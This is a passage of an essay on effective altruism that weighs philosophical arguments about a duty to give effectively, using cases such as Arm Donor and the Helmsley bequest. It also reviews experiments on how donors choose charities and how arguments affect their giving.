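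People who pay into a donor-advised fund can't take the money back, but they can recommend later which charities should get it. By McMahan's reasoning, they are like a rescuer already inside a burning building. They have already given up the money, so they must send it where it does far more good, though a donor who writes a cheque straight to a charity has no such duty. Helmsley's trustees also gave up nothing of their own, because the money was never theirs. Whatever they owed to her wishes, they couldn't use the cost of giving to justify choosing a hospital in New York over a much more effective charity.

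Few people will believe that paying into a fund first makes such a difference, and Theron Pummer's Arm Donor case is a good reason not to. In it, you choose between saving the one person on track A and the hundred on track B before you lose your arm, and the one loses out if you choose the hundred. Yet it seems wrong to save the one. Real donors also choose before they pay, and Pummer points out that even people who have publicly pledged a share of their income can decide not to pay, unlike someone who has already run into a fire.

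If the verdict in Arm Donor is right, it doesn't matter whether the choice comes before or after the sacrifice, or that someone loses whichever way you choose. McMahan's argument then rests only on the rescuer's love of birds. Someone who picked the bird's entrance on a whim would be doing the same thing as Pummer's rescuer on track A.

McMahan finds it counterintuitive that, on his own conclusion, the rescuer may go in for the bird when she could save the child at no greater risk, and he lists other results he doesn't want. Suppose a couple are free to have a child or not. They could have a child whose life would go very well, or have the same child in circumstances that would make its life go worse and be no easier for them. His reasoning seems to imply that the second choice is permissible. The same applies if the two possible children would be different people, although most of us think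 the couple should have the child who would be better off.

He suggests that the rescuer who saves the bird may act wrongly but not impermissibly, as he said of the racist who saves only the white person, though he finds this less plausible when there are two entrances. He also suggests that effective altruists could instead argue that morality requires much more sacrifice than people suppose, so that fewer good acts are optional.

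### Is doing the most good the default?

Thomas Sinclair's objection applies even to donors with no favourite cause. In *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, he argues that Pummer's and Horton's inferences from rescues to donations come from "half-hearted" non-consequentialism. On this kind of view, people must do the most good unless they have an excuse, and the usual excuse is the size of the sacrifice. A donor may therefore keep $5,000, because giving it up is a real loss. But giving it to charity A costs the donor exactly as much as giving it to charity B, so the donor has no excuse for choosing the one that does less good.

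A "thoroughgoing" non-consequentialist thinks our duties come from the claims that particular people have on us, not from a default duty to do the most good. If you promised to repay a neighbour, the neighbour has a claim to the money, and a child drowning in front of you perhaps has a claim to your help. Where nobody has a claim, you don't need an excuse for doing less good than you could. On this view, we can't infer anything about the choice between A and B from the donor's freedom to keep the money until we know whether A's or B's patients have a claim to the donor's help.

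Suppose you spend $50 on a cake for the people who work on the third floor, though you have no tie to them or to the people on the fourth floor, who like cake far more. You have surely done nothing wrong. But if doing the most good is the default, it's hard to see what excuses you, since the cake costs the same wherever you take it. A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist can explain that you did nothing wrong because nobody on either floor had a claim to a cake.

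Sinclair's view can still explain much of what people think about rescues. If the rescuer in the collapsing building will lose both arms anyway, the second child has a claim to be rescued, because saving that child now requires no further sacrifice. According to a summary of *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, Sinclair grants that someone might build an argument for effective giving on claims like this one. But he thinks the argument would have to assume that individuals have extensive duties to rescue strangers, which many people dispute, and would apply only to gifts that satisfy claims. Even then, donors might not have to help the larger number, because people's claims are separate and may not add up.

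Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, accept much of this challenge. They start from a rescue where you could give up an arm to save either one stranger or five, and offer two principles that would explain why saving the one is wrong. Under the stronger principle, Costless Good, it is wrong to bear a cost to promote some good when you could bear the same cost to promote a greater good. They concede that this principle is controversial, and it does seem to forbid the third-floor cake.

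Their other principle, Costless Aid, applies only to claims. A person has a claim to aid if they are badly off enough and you can benefit them enough. It is wrong to bear a cost to satisfy one set of claims when you could satisfy a weightier set at the same cost. The cake is permissible because office workers who like cake aren't badly off, so they have no claims. But A's and B's patients will all die without help, so they all have claims. If numbers count, the claims of the people B would save are weightier, and the donor who gives must choose B. Horton and Pummer think even thoroughgoing non-consequentialists can accept this.

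Someone who thinks distant strangers have no claims on us will still reject Costless Aid. But it assumes less than Sinclair feared, because a claim need not create a duty to give. The cost to the donor may be reason enough to leave every claim unmet.

Costless Aid also has an odd gap. Opera-goers aren't badly off, so a donor who gives to an opera house satisfies no claims. Taken literally, the principle rules out giving to the less effective of two malaria charities but doesn't rule out giving to the opera. It wouldn't rule out Helmsley's bequest either, if dogs can't have claims to aid. A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist could close the gap by arguing that if sick children have claims, and only the loss of her money excuses Helmsley from meeting them, she no longer has that excuse when she gives the money away anyway. This would apply whether she gave it to a malaria charity that does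 little good, to dogs or to an opera house, though she could still say that she cared about the dogs.

### A parent who died of cancer

Suppose Nina's mother died of cancer, and Nina wants to give cancer research $5,500 that she is free to keep. Assume the money would do ten times as much good if spent on malaria nets. If she spent it on nets, she would lose both the money and the chance to fight the disease that killed her mother.

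Brian Berkey thinks cases like Nina's cause serious trouble for the efficiency duty. Effective altruists like this duty partly because it seems to let them tell people where to give without saying how much anyone must give. *Effectiveness and Demandingness* (Berkey 2020) argues that the duty applies in only a narrow range of cases. If we require so little sacrifice that a well-off person may keep their money, we will often also have to let them give it to a cause they love. Effective altruists who want to criticise ineffective giving more widely must therefore accept that well-off people have at least a fairly demanding duty to give, a conclusion close to Berg's.

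The weights Samuel Scheffler proposed show how the two kinds of leniency are linked. Nina is otherwise like the accountant discussed earlier, who earns $80,000. On the scale used there, saving a child is worth 1,000 units, and a first gift of $5,500 makes the donor 5 units worse off. Nina's gift to cancer research then does 100 units of good, and giving to nets would do 900 more. The last column shows how much worse off the switch would have to make her, on top of losing the money, for her to be allowed to refuse it.

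| Weight on Nina's own interests | Weighted cost of giving $5,500 | May she keep it? | Extra loss that excuses choosing cancer research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | No | 9 units |
| 250 | 1,250 | Yes | 3.6 units |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | Yes | 0.9 units |

With a weight of 1,000, Nina may keep the money, and even a mild preference for cancer research excuses her from buying nets. With a weight of 100, she must give the money, and her attachment would have to matter to her nearly twice as much as the $5,500 before she could choose cancer research. The efficiency duty matters most in the middle row, where she is free not to give but may choose cancer research only if her attachment matters to her almost three quarters as much as the money. Many donors who like a charity probably don't care about it that much, so the duty would still apply to them, though a daughter who nursed her mother for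 years may well.

These figures count only the *extra* loss from giving to nets instead of cancer research. McMahan, by contrast, argues that Helmsley had no duty to accept the loss of giving money to dogs, so she can't have had a duty to accept the even greater loss of giving it to people. By this reasoning, any extra loss, however small, is a sufficient excuse.

Pummer tests this with a variant of Arm Donor. You can save one person by losing your arm, or a hundred by losing your arm and getting a mild sore throat. Saving the hundred is the greater sacrifice, and you don't have to lose an arm for anybody. But it still seems wrong to let ninety-nine more people die to avoid a sore throat. If so, we should ask how much more you would sacrifice by choosing the better act, and whether the difference is large enough to excuse choosing the worse one.

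Pummer therefore offers stronger versions of Avoid Gratuitous Worseness. The weak version applies only when the better act costs you no more. A version he calls "still pretty weak" also applies when the better act costs you slightly more, and he finds it just as plausible. The moderate version covers moderate extra costs, and the strong version covers even large ones. He thinks the principles become less plausible as they get stronger, and doesn't say exactly where to stop.

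He also thinks the kind of sacrifice matters. He finds it plausible that a moderate setback to your *projects* doesn't excuse you from doing much more good, while a moderate loss of *well-being* is a better excuse. This would count against Nina if fighting cancer is a project and she would be about as happy whatever she did with the money. Someone who agrees with Bernard Williams that our projects make us who we are will think this is backwards. People often give up comfort for their projects, and would feel worse about betraying them than about being uncomfortable.

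Nina may say that she isn't thinking about her own losses, and that she owes it to her mother to fight cancer. Pummer mentions a possible reason of this type. If a drunk driver killed my friend, that might by itself give me a reason to campaign against drunk driving, even if campaigning did nothing for my happiness or my projects. Such reasons, if they exist, resemble a parent's reason to save their own child, but they are probably weaker, because Nina's gift can no longer help her mother. The people it may help are strangers to her, like the children who need nets.

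Helmsley's love of dogs could count as an excuse in the same way, but her apparent dislike of people probably couldn't. McMahan doubts that every aversion creates a cost that matters, and says that a racist's disgust at saving a black person doesn't excuse him. So if Helmsley crossed out health care for the poor because she disliked them, her dislike didn't excuse leaving them nothing. Pummer allows that people who are very badly off, or who have already made large sacrifices for others, may not have to bear even a slight extra cost. Helmsley wasn't badly off, and on his view it was wrong to leave the fortune to dogs if she was only slightly fonder of them than of people.

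Nina's attachment also doesn't excuse her from comparing cancer charities. Pummer points out that charities working on the same cause are often equally close to a donor's heart, yet achieve very different amounts with the same money. If Nina gives to one of two cancer charities, and one funds far better research, she must choose that one, because she gives up nothing she cares about by doing so. McMahan's argument about love of a cause gives no reason to reject this, though Pummer's point wouldn't cover a donor devoted to the particular hospital that treated her mother.

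How much this adds depends on whether donors can tell which charity will do more good. Nina's choice between two research charities is harder than a choice between two net charities, since nobody knows beforehand which laboratory will find a useful drug. The duty covers only choices where a donor can reasonably expect one charity to do much more good, so it may require little of her beyond avoiding charities that waste money.

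Nina could also split her gift, giving $1,500 to cancer research and $4,000 to nets. The sacrifice of an arm to save someone can't be divided this way. Pummer argues that a donor's attachment may permit giving part of the money to the charity they love, and that the rest must then go to the more effective one. This argument is plausible if Nina mainly wants to do something about cancer, because the first $1,500 would satisfy most of that wish. It is less plausible if she wants to endow a prize in her mother's name that costs $5,500.

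The option of splitting a gift greatly limits Berkey's conclusion. An attachment strong enough to excuse some ineffective giving seldom excuses all of it, so the efficiency duty can still apply to part of the gift. Helmsley could have paid for a great many dog shelters with a tenth of her fortune and left the rest for health care, as in the clause she crossed out.

### Requiring and permitting reasons

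In *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Pummer no longer just assumes for the sake of argument that people may keep their money. He adapts a distinction from Joshua Gert, which Ryan Davis also uses, to separate requiring reasons, which tend to create duties, from permitting reasons, which only weaken or block duties. For example, you have a requiring reason not to push a stranger to the ground. But if a gunman is about to shoot you and you can escape only by pushing past the stranger, saving your own life is a permitting reason to do it.

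Sinclair sets out the book's argument in a later article. According to Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, it has three main premises:

1. There are requiring reasons to help people everywhere, because millions of people in severe poverty need help as badly as the child in the pond.
2. Requiring reasons add up, so the reasons to save a larger group can defeat the reasons to save a smaller one.
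3. Our permitting reasons, which come from cost, from our freedom to run our own lives and from our ties to particular people and causes, are not strong enough to excuse us from giving a significant amount.

Pummer concludes that many of us must spend at least 10 per cent of our time and money on helping others. Anyone who does only this minimum must use all of it as cost-effectively as possible.

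This is the kind of unconditional duty that Berkey thinks effective altruists need. If Nina gives exactly a tenth of her $80,000 income, all $8,000 must now go to the most effective charities, and she has to pay for cancer research out of what is left. Her attachment could still excuse her from giving more, or perhaps affect where the additional money goes. The conclusion will disappoint people who liked the efficiency duty because it let them avoid arguing about how much to give.

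The critical commentary *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* also questions how the parts of this theory fit together. Pummer wants numbers to matter in a rescue without letting any number of tiny benefits outweigh a life. On his view, requiring reasons add up to some extent, while permitting reasons are "individualist". One way to understand this is that you weigh your reason to refuse against each person's need separately, so keeping your arm is no harder to justify when a hundred people are on the track than when one is. But when you decide which train to stop, the hundred outweigh the one. The commentary finds the idea promising but concludes that combining the two kinds of reason takes more work than Pummer suggests.

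### Noticing that someone needs help

Sinclair mainly disputes the first premise, that we have requiring reasons to help needy people everywhere. Pummer defends it by changing one detail of a rescue at a time. In one of his cases, you are hiking abroad when a red dot on your phone's map shows that a boulder is rolling towards a stranger on the other side of a wall. You can tap a button and pay to have a bulldozer block the boulder. Pummer thinks it makes no difference whether the stranger is ten feet or a thousand miles away, or whether the phone shows a video of them screaming.

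Sinclair agrees that none of these details matters by itself, but he thinks it matters whether you have noticed and engaged with the person's plight. Suppose George, in New York, dials a wrong number and reaches Roman in Massachusetts, who collapses with a ruptured aneurysm while they are talking. George must call an ambulance, although Roman is far away and George can't see him. Now suppose you are cycling to work past a school with a broken gate. A five-year-old has slipped out and is about to fall into a dangerous river beside the path. You would see the child if you looked, but you don't, and the child drowns. Sinclair thinks you haven't done the kind of wrong that a person does by walking away from the pond, even if you have spent years warning the authorities that this would happen.

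Sinclair's explanation begins with blame. When someone walks past a drowning child, we resent it because it seems to show that the child doesn't matter to them in the most basic way, which he calls "recognition failure". A requiring reason is one that makes us presume such a failure if a person ignores it. A permitting reason rebuts the presumption. If you stayed out of the pond because you have a severe allergy to water, for instance, we stop blaming you once you explain. The cyclist who says "I didn't see" is explaining why they don't need a permitting reason, rather than offering one.

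Sinclair thinks most donors are more like the cyclist than the person at the pond. They know that poverty kills children, just as the cyclist knows that the gate is dangerous, but they are rarely aware of a particular child they could save and have decided not to help. So their failure to give doesn't show that they place little value on anyone's life.

The obvious objection is that we should look for people in need. A father who doesn't think to check on his baby in the bath isn't excused because he didn't notice the danger. Sinclair replies that we expect parents to watch out for their own children, but nobody has shown that we have a similar duty to every stranger. He allows that ignoring distant need may be wrong in some other way, and doesn't claim to have fully defended his theory. But he argues that Pummer can't reach his conclusion from judgments about cases alone, and must also defend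 a theory of what we owe people whose needs we haven't noticed.

This is a fair criticism of the method, but the cyclist is a poor model for most of the donors in dispute. The cyclist may be excused only because they don't know that there is a child by the river at that moment. Suppose they got a message, with no name or picture, saying that a child had fallen in and that they could open a safety gate downstream by paying $6,000. A well-off cyclist who read it and rode on would seem to have done something very like leaving the child in the pond. Someone who has read GiveWell's figures knows almost as much, but not which child would die without the money.

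Sinclair's theory also has an awkward result for a donor choosing between charities. Suppose our donor has met one of A's patients but knows B's patients only as a number in a report. The donor is fully engaged with the patient they have met and hardly at all with B's patients. If engagement is what creates a requiring reason, that patient may have a stronger claim to the $5,000 than anyone B would save, even though the money would save a life at B and would give the patient at most about a one in twenty chance of survival. Peter Unger would say that this result reflects a bias toward whoever is most salient, and that a theory which makes our duties follow our attention treats that bias as a moral rule.

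## How donors choose: the experiments

Philosophers who write about giving often appeal to what most people would think, usually without asking them. Theron Pummer kept an informal count, in which about half of his listeners accepted the Common Assumption, but he had no evidence for his guess that donors wouldn't respond to his view by keeping their money. Psychologists and economists have asked thousands of people how they choose charities, and have sometimes given them real money to donate. Their experiments show what people believe and whether a new fact or argument changes what they do. The experiments can't show whether a duty exists, since most people could be wrong about it, but some test the judgments that philosophers rely on.

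### How big do people think the gap is?

In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024), Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola argue that most people underestimate how much charities differ. With several colleagues, they had asked four groups to compare the most cost-effective charity helping the world's poorest people with an average one. In one version of the question, people estimated how much money the average charity would need to save as many lives as the best one saves with $1,000.

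| Who answered | Number of people | How many times as cost-effective is the best charity? (median answer) |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 168 | 1.5 to 2, depending on the question |
| People at Oxford University, mostly students | 200 | 2 |
| Effective altruists | 861 | 50 |
| Experts on global poverty | 45 | 100 |

The Americans also guessed that the best charity could save a life for $100 and an average one for $150. GiveWell's estimates for its top charities run to thousands of dollars, so they greatly underestimated both the cost of saving a life and the differences between charities. People who had given to charity in the previous year guessed no more accurately than people who hadn't.

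The experts' answer is less reliable than it looks. Only 45 of the 78 people who started the survey finished it and identified as experts, and the researchers admitted to them that the question was vague. The answer also depends heavily on whether "average" means the mean or the median, because the best health programmes in the data discussed earlier beat the median by far more than they beat the mean. But even the threefold gap at the low end of 80,000 Hours' estimate is bigger than most members of the public guessed.

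The researchers then asked 423 Americans to imagine dividing $100 between two charities that give out medicine for mosquito-borne infections in an African town, one highly cost-effective and the other average. People could give the whole $100 to the better charity, or $60 to it and $40 to the other. Among those who weren't told how much more cost-effective the better charity was, 37 per cent gave it everything. The share was 38 per cent among people told that it was 1.5 times as cost-effective, and 56 per cent among those told that it was 100 times as cost-effective.

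The information changed the choice of about one person in six. The other 44 per cent still gave $40 to the worse charity, although the information they had been given implied that this did less good than giving everything to the better one. Some people may have thought that a charity which does 1.5 times as much good should get 1.5 times as much money, which gives the $60 and $40 split. This is a mistake, because if every dollar does more good at one charity, giving all the money there does the most good. The money was imaginary, and the two charities did nearly the same work. When the researchers tried charities with different causes, the results were mixed.

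Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, also found that donors have misconceptions about disaster relief, overhead costs and the relative merits of local and foreign charities. When they asked 170 people to name a highly effective charity, only five named one that expert researchers had identified. In a survey of 3,000 Americans cited by Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), 33 per cent said they researched the charities they considered, and 9 per cent said they based their giving on evidence of relative effectiveness.

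### Choosing the favourite anyway

Better information wouldn't be enough if donors don't think they should choose by results. In *Impediments to effective altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 126 people how they ought to make six kinds of decision, on a scale from 1 (by objective measures) to 7 (by personal taste). Choosing a charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant, and only choosing a work of art scored higher. Choosing an investment scored 3.74 and choosing a medical treatment scored 3.42.

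They then asked 401 people to imagine spending $250 through a website that rated 18 options for effectiveness. Half thought they were choosing a charity and half a stock. Among the investors, 50 per cent chose the highest-rated stock, but only 32 per cent of the donors chose the highest-rated charity. People thought it slightly more possible to rate charities objectively than stocks, so disbelief in the ratings doesn't explain the difference.

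The top few ratings were within a few points of each other, so a donor who chose a favourite rated 96 over a charity rated 99 gave up little effectiveness. About two thirds of donors chose to see the list sorted by effectiveness, and on average donors picked roughly the fourth-best option. In a later version with ratings spread between 0 and 100, more people chose the best charity, though still fewer than chose the best stock.

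In another of their experiments, 404 people judged which charity would do the most good and which one a donor should give to. The donor, Mary, was choosing between a charity that would feed five children in Africa for a month with $100 and one that would give a homeless person in her own community two hours of job training. When the researchers described Mary as emotionally drawn to local causes, people tended to say that she should give to the local charity even though they thought the African one would do the greatest good.

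Two results fit what philosophers have said about personal ties. People were more likely to choose the most effective charity when the charities worked on similar causes. Pummer thinks Nina's attachment to cancer research doesn't excuse choosing a less effective charity in such cases. People also chose differently when the money wasn't theirs. In an experiment with 419 participants in Britain, some imagined making a donation to a medical research centre and others imagined being its president. They could fund research on arthritis, rated 92 for effectiveness, heart disease, rated 86, or cancer, rated 74. The presidents had about twice the donors' odds of choosing a higher-rated department. When there were no ratings, the two groups made similar choices. By this standard, Leona Helmsley could give to a cause she felt attached to, but her trustees should have considered effectiveness.

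Helmsley's preference for dogs was also fairly typical. When Caviola and two other colleagues asked people to divide $100 between a charity for dogs and one for pigs, participants gave the dog charity $69 on average.

*Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025) reports that some of these habits appeared again when researchers repeated four older studies with 1,403 Americans. Participants favoured charities with low overheads, charities that had spent little in the past, and people in their own group, and they liked to spread their money across several charities. Most of these effects were at least half a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. Preferring charities with low past costs confuses a charity's record with what an additional donation would achieve.

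### Evidence in the post

Economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested what happens when a charity tells its donors that it works. According to J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, they worked with Freedom from Hunger, which combines small loans with training. A randomised trial in Peru had found that women offered both had 16 per cent higher profits than women who weren't. In 2007 and 2008 the charity wrote to 21,643 recent donors. Some got only the usual letter. Others also got a story about a woman the charity had helped, and a third group got the same story with a new last paragraph about the scientific evidence.

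Overall, the evidence made no difference to whether people gave or how much. But people who had previously given $100 or more gave an average of $12.98 more than the comparison group's $92.17, or about 14 per cent more. Among people who had previously given less than $100, the share who gave fell by 1.4 percentage points, from 27.5 per cent. Karlan and Wood suggest that larger donors cared more about impact, and that the analysis distracted smaller donors from the story.

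The explanation is plausible, but differences between groups within an experiment are more likely to be flukes than the experiment's overall result is. According to a review described in UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, repeat experiments on giving consistently find weaker effects than the originals. The letters also went to people who had already chosen this charity, so they could test whether evidence makes donors more generous but not whether it would make them switch charities.

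### Is it wrong to give to the worse charity?

Pummer thinks it is very often wrong to give to an ineffective charity, even when it wouldn't be wrong to give nothing. Schubert and Caviola asked members of the public to imagine getting leaflets from two charities that protect children from malaria in different towns, one of which could save ten times as many children as the other with the same money. Most people said it wouldn't be wrong to give to neither, and that it wouldn't be wrong to give to the less effective one.

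This result is awkward for Pummer because the case closely resembles our donor's choice between A and B, and involves no personal tie, such as a dead parent or a beloved hospital, that might excuse the worse choice. The researchers also found that the more strongly people thought it obligatory to give, the more they thought it obligatory to give effectively. We would expect this if many people accept the Common Assumption and think that someone who is free not to give is free to give anywhere.

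The researchers asked another group to imagine a pond where they could save either ten children or one other child at no risk, but had no time to save all eleven. They tended to say they had to save someone, and were more inclined than the leaflet group to say they had to save the larger number. In further cases, the larger group included everyone in the smaller one, as in Joe Horton's collapsing building, and most people consistently thought it wrong to save only the smaller group.

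Many people therefore share Horton's verdict on the building and Parfit's on the stranger's two arms. They seem to object to waste, where someone could have been saved without loss to anyone. They are much less troubled when helping more people means passing over someone else, which is the difference McMahan pointed to between Parfit's case and Helmsley's bequest. The pond result doesn't settle the dispute about Arm Donor, because saving a child from this pond was safe, so the rescuer had no excuse for doing nothing. Pummer needs a case where the rescuer may refuse to help at all but must choose the hundred if they do help.

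Whether anyone else could help predicted people's answers better than any other difference between the pond and the leaflets. When others might step in, people felt less obliged to help and less obliged to help well. Singer has argued since 1972 that the presence of other people doesn't excuse anyone from helping, so a follower of Singer will say that the experiment has found the source of the mistake. Peter Unger would presumably add that the children in the leaflet are easier to ignore than the children in the pond.

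These replies may be right, but Pummer asks us to trust our reaction to two runaway trains and to reason from it to donations. If most people react to the donation itself in the opposite way, he needs a reason to trust the first reaction over the second. His reason is that a general principle explains the reaction to the trains, and nobody has found an equally good principle that explains why donations should be special, though Sinclair thinks he has. The survey can't settle their disagreement, because respondents, unlike philosophers, don't have to make their answers consistent. It does show that a philosopher who simply asserts that choosing the worse charity is "clearly wrong" is reporting a minority view.

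Berman and colleagues tested how people judge a donor's choice. They told 227 people about Mr Peterson, who gives money to a department of a medical research centre. People rated the quality of his decision at 5.56 out of 7 when he chose the most effective department and 4.83 when he chose the least effective. Their ratings of how altruistic his decision was also fell only a little, from 5.78 to 5.19. When he was instead the centre's president, the quality rating fell much further, from 5.65 to 3.89.

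The experiment didn't include a Mr Peterson who kept the money, so it can't show directly whether people think worse of a bad giver than of a non-giver. But Schubert and Caviola report that observers judge donors mainly by how much they sacrifice, and by that measure the bad giver does better than the non-giver. This fits Pummer's view of the rescuer in Arm Donor who saves only the one. It also suggests that a norm against ineffective giving would be hard to enforce through blame, because people don't see the bad choice as a sign of bad character.

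Some kinds of effective giving may damage a person's reputation. *Biased benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2021) found that when someone helps a distant person at the expense of someone closer, observers cooperate with them less and expect them to be worse in relationships. Donors who give to malaria nets instead of a cousin's fundraising appeal may be judged this way even if their choice is right.

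### Can an argument raise donations?

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested whether arguing for a duty to give affects how much people donate. They compared Singer's pond argument, with an added explanation that people evolved to favour those near them, to the kind of appeal charities use, a photograph and story about one poor child. Each participant had a chance of winning $100 and decided beforehand how much of it to give to a charity recommended by GiveWell. The researchers analysed the answers of 975 American adults.

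| What people read first | Average gift out of $100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| The appeal about one child | $45.51 |
| The appeal, then the argument | $43.94 |
| The argument, then the appeal | $47.40 |

The argument did about as well as the appeal, and combining them didn't reliably help. The evidence for the argument alone is fairly weak, since its effect only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance on a one-sided test for an increase.

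The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had been trying for some time to write an argument that would get people to give more to charity. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022), stories about a child helped by donations increased giving in every experiment, while arguments did so only in some. The texts that worked increased gifts by about $1 out of a possible $10. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the arguments were just badly written, so he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize for a better one.

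Schwitzgebel described the contest in Nautilus. In April 2020 about 2,500 people each read one of the 20 most promising entries, and the best five went through to a second round, where about 335 people read each argument and 471 read a passage from a science textbook. Everyone had a one in ten chance of a $10 bonus and could promise some of it to charity. People who read the textbook passage gave $2.58 on average, and those who read an argument gave an average of $3.32 to $3.98, depending on which one they read. Singer and Lindauer's argument won narrowly. They wrote that $25 could prevent someone going blind from trachoma, asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight, and suggested that a poor child's suffering must matter at least a thousandth as much.

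The $25 came from the same 2006 figures that had misled Toby Ord, and preventing a case of blindness probably costs at least $100. The argument still holds at the higher cost, since parents would pay far more than $100 for their own child, but the readers who gave did so partly because of a false price.

With other colleagues, Schwitzgebel and Cushman later tested all 90 entries on about 9,000 people, and Schwitzgebel posted a first analysis on The Splintered Mind (2024). People gave $3.76 on average after reading an argument that mentioned children, compared with $3.26 after one that didn't. Arguments that appealed to the reader's own interest did worse than the rest, and answering objections may have reduced donations. The six arguments that moved from a nearby person to a distant one, as Singer's pond argument does, raised $3.85 on average, compared with $3.38 for the others. But each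 feature appeared alongside several others, and only about a hundred people read each argument, so these comparisons are rough.

The most successful of the 90, which raised $4.88, adapted the text that Lindauer's group had used. It included the pond and the evolutionary explanation, and told readers that "FIVE DOLLARS could buy us a large cappuccino" or save a life. Five dollars buys roughly one net. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 per life, a $5 gift has about a one in 1,100 chance of saving anyone. If much of the effect came from the $5 claim, the experiment is partly evidence that people give more when they think saving a life is cheap, which the American survey shows they already think.

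A commenter on The Splintered Mind raised a different doubt. Someone who has made helping others a serious aim, as Kant or Robert Noggle would want, may already give plenty and have no reason to give this particular $10. The commenter had students who gave to charity after reading Singer, but those he followed up had stopped once the term ended. Schwitzgebel agreed that lifetime giving would be a better measure, and offered the closest figures he had, from a survey of professors. Among those who gave anything in 2008, ethicists reported giving 3.7 per cent of their income, other philosophers 2.6 per cent and professors in other subjects 3.6 per cent. A career spent on moral arguments seems to make little difference to giving, at least compared with a career outside philosophy.

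These experiments tested whether people would give. The researchers chose the charities, so even the winning text did not have to persuade anyone to abandon a favourite. The experiments did not test whether donors who came to believe in the efficiency duty would switch charities, carry on as before or stop giving.

### Letting donors keep their favourite

Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, worked with donors' existing attachments by letting them split a gift between their favourite charity and a highly effective one that experts had recommended. Offering the split raised donations to effective charities by 76 per cent without making people less willing to give, and the researchers raised them by a further 55 per cent.

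Splitting a gift between a favourite charity and a more effective one can do far more good than giving it all to the favourite. Suppose the effective charity does twenty units of good per dollar and the favourite does one. A donor who gives $100 to the favourite does 100 units of good. If they split the gift equally, they do 1,050, more than half of the 2,000 they would do by giving it all to the effective charity. Bundling works best on the people least likely to be moved by an argument for efficiency. In the experiment with the $60 and $40 options, donors also liked to split, but this wasted money because they had no favourite to start from and could have given everything to the better charity.

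Other people also approve of splitting. In *Distributing Help Enhances Moral Judgment* (2026), Lucheschi and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,495 people from three culturally distant populations. Observers judged it more moral to share help among several recipients than to give it all to one, because they saw donors who shared it as more committed to the cause. A donor who gives everything to the best charity may therefore seem less committed than one who splits the same sum and does less good.

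On Pummer's view, some of these donors are right to split their gifts and others are wrong to. Nina may be entitled to give part of her money to cancer research, but someone who splits a gift only because it feels nicer should send the whole sum to the effective charity. A fundraiser who tells them this might lose the half that the effective charity would have received. Pummer can accept that the fundraiser should keep quiet and still hold that the second donor has a duty to give the whole sum to the effective charity.
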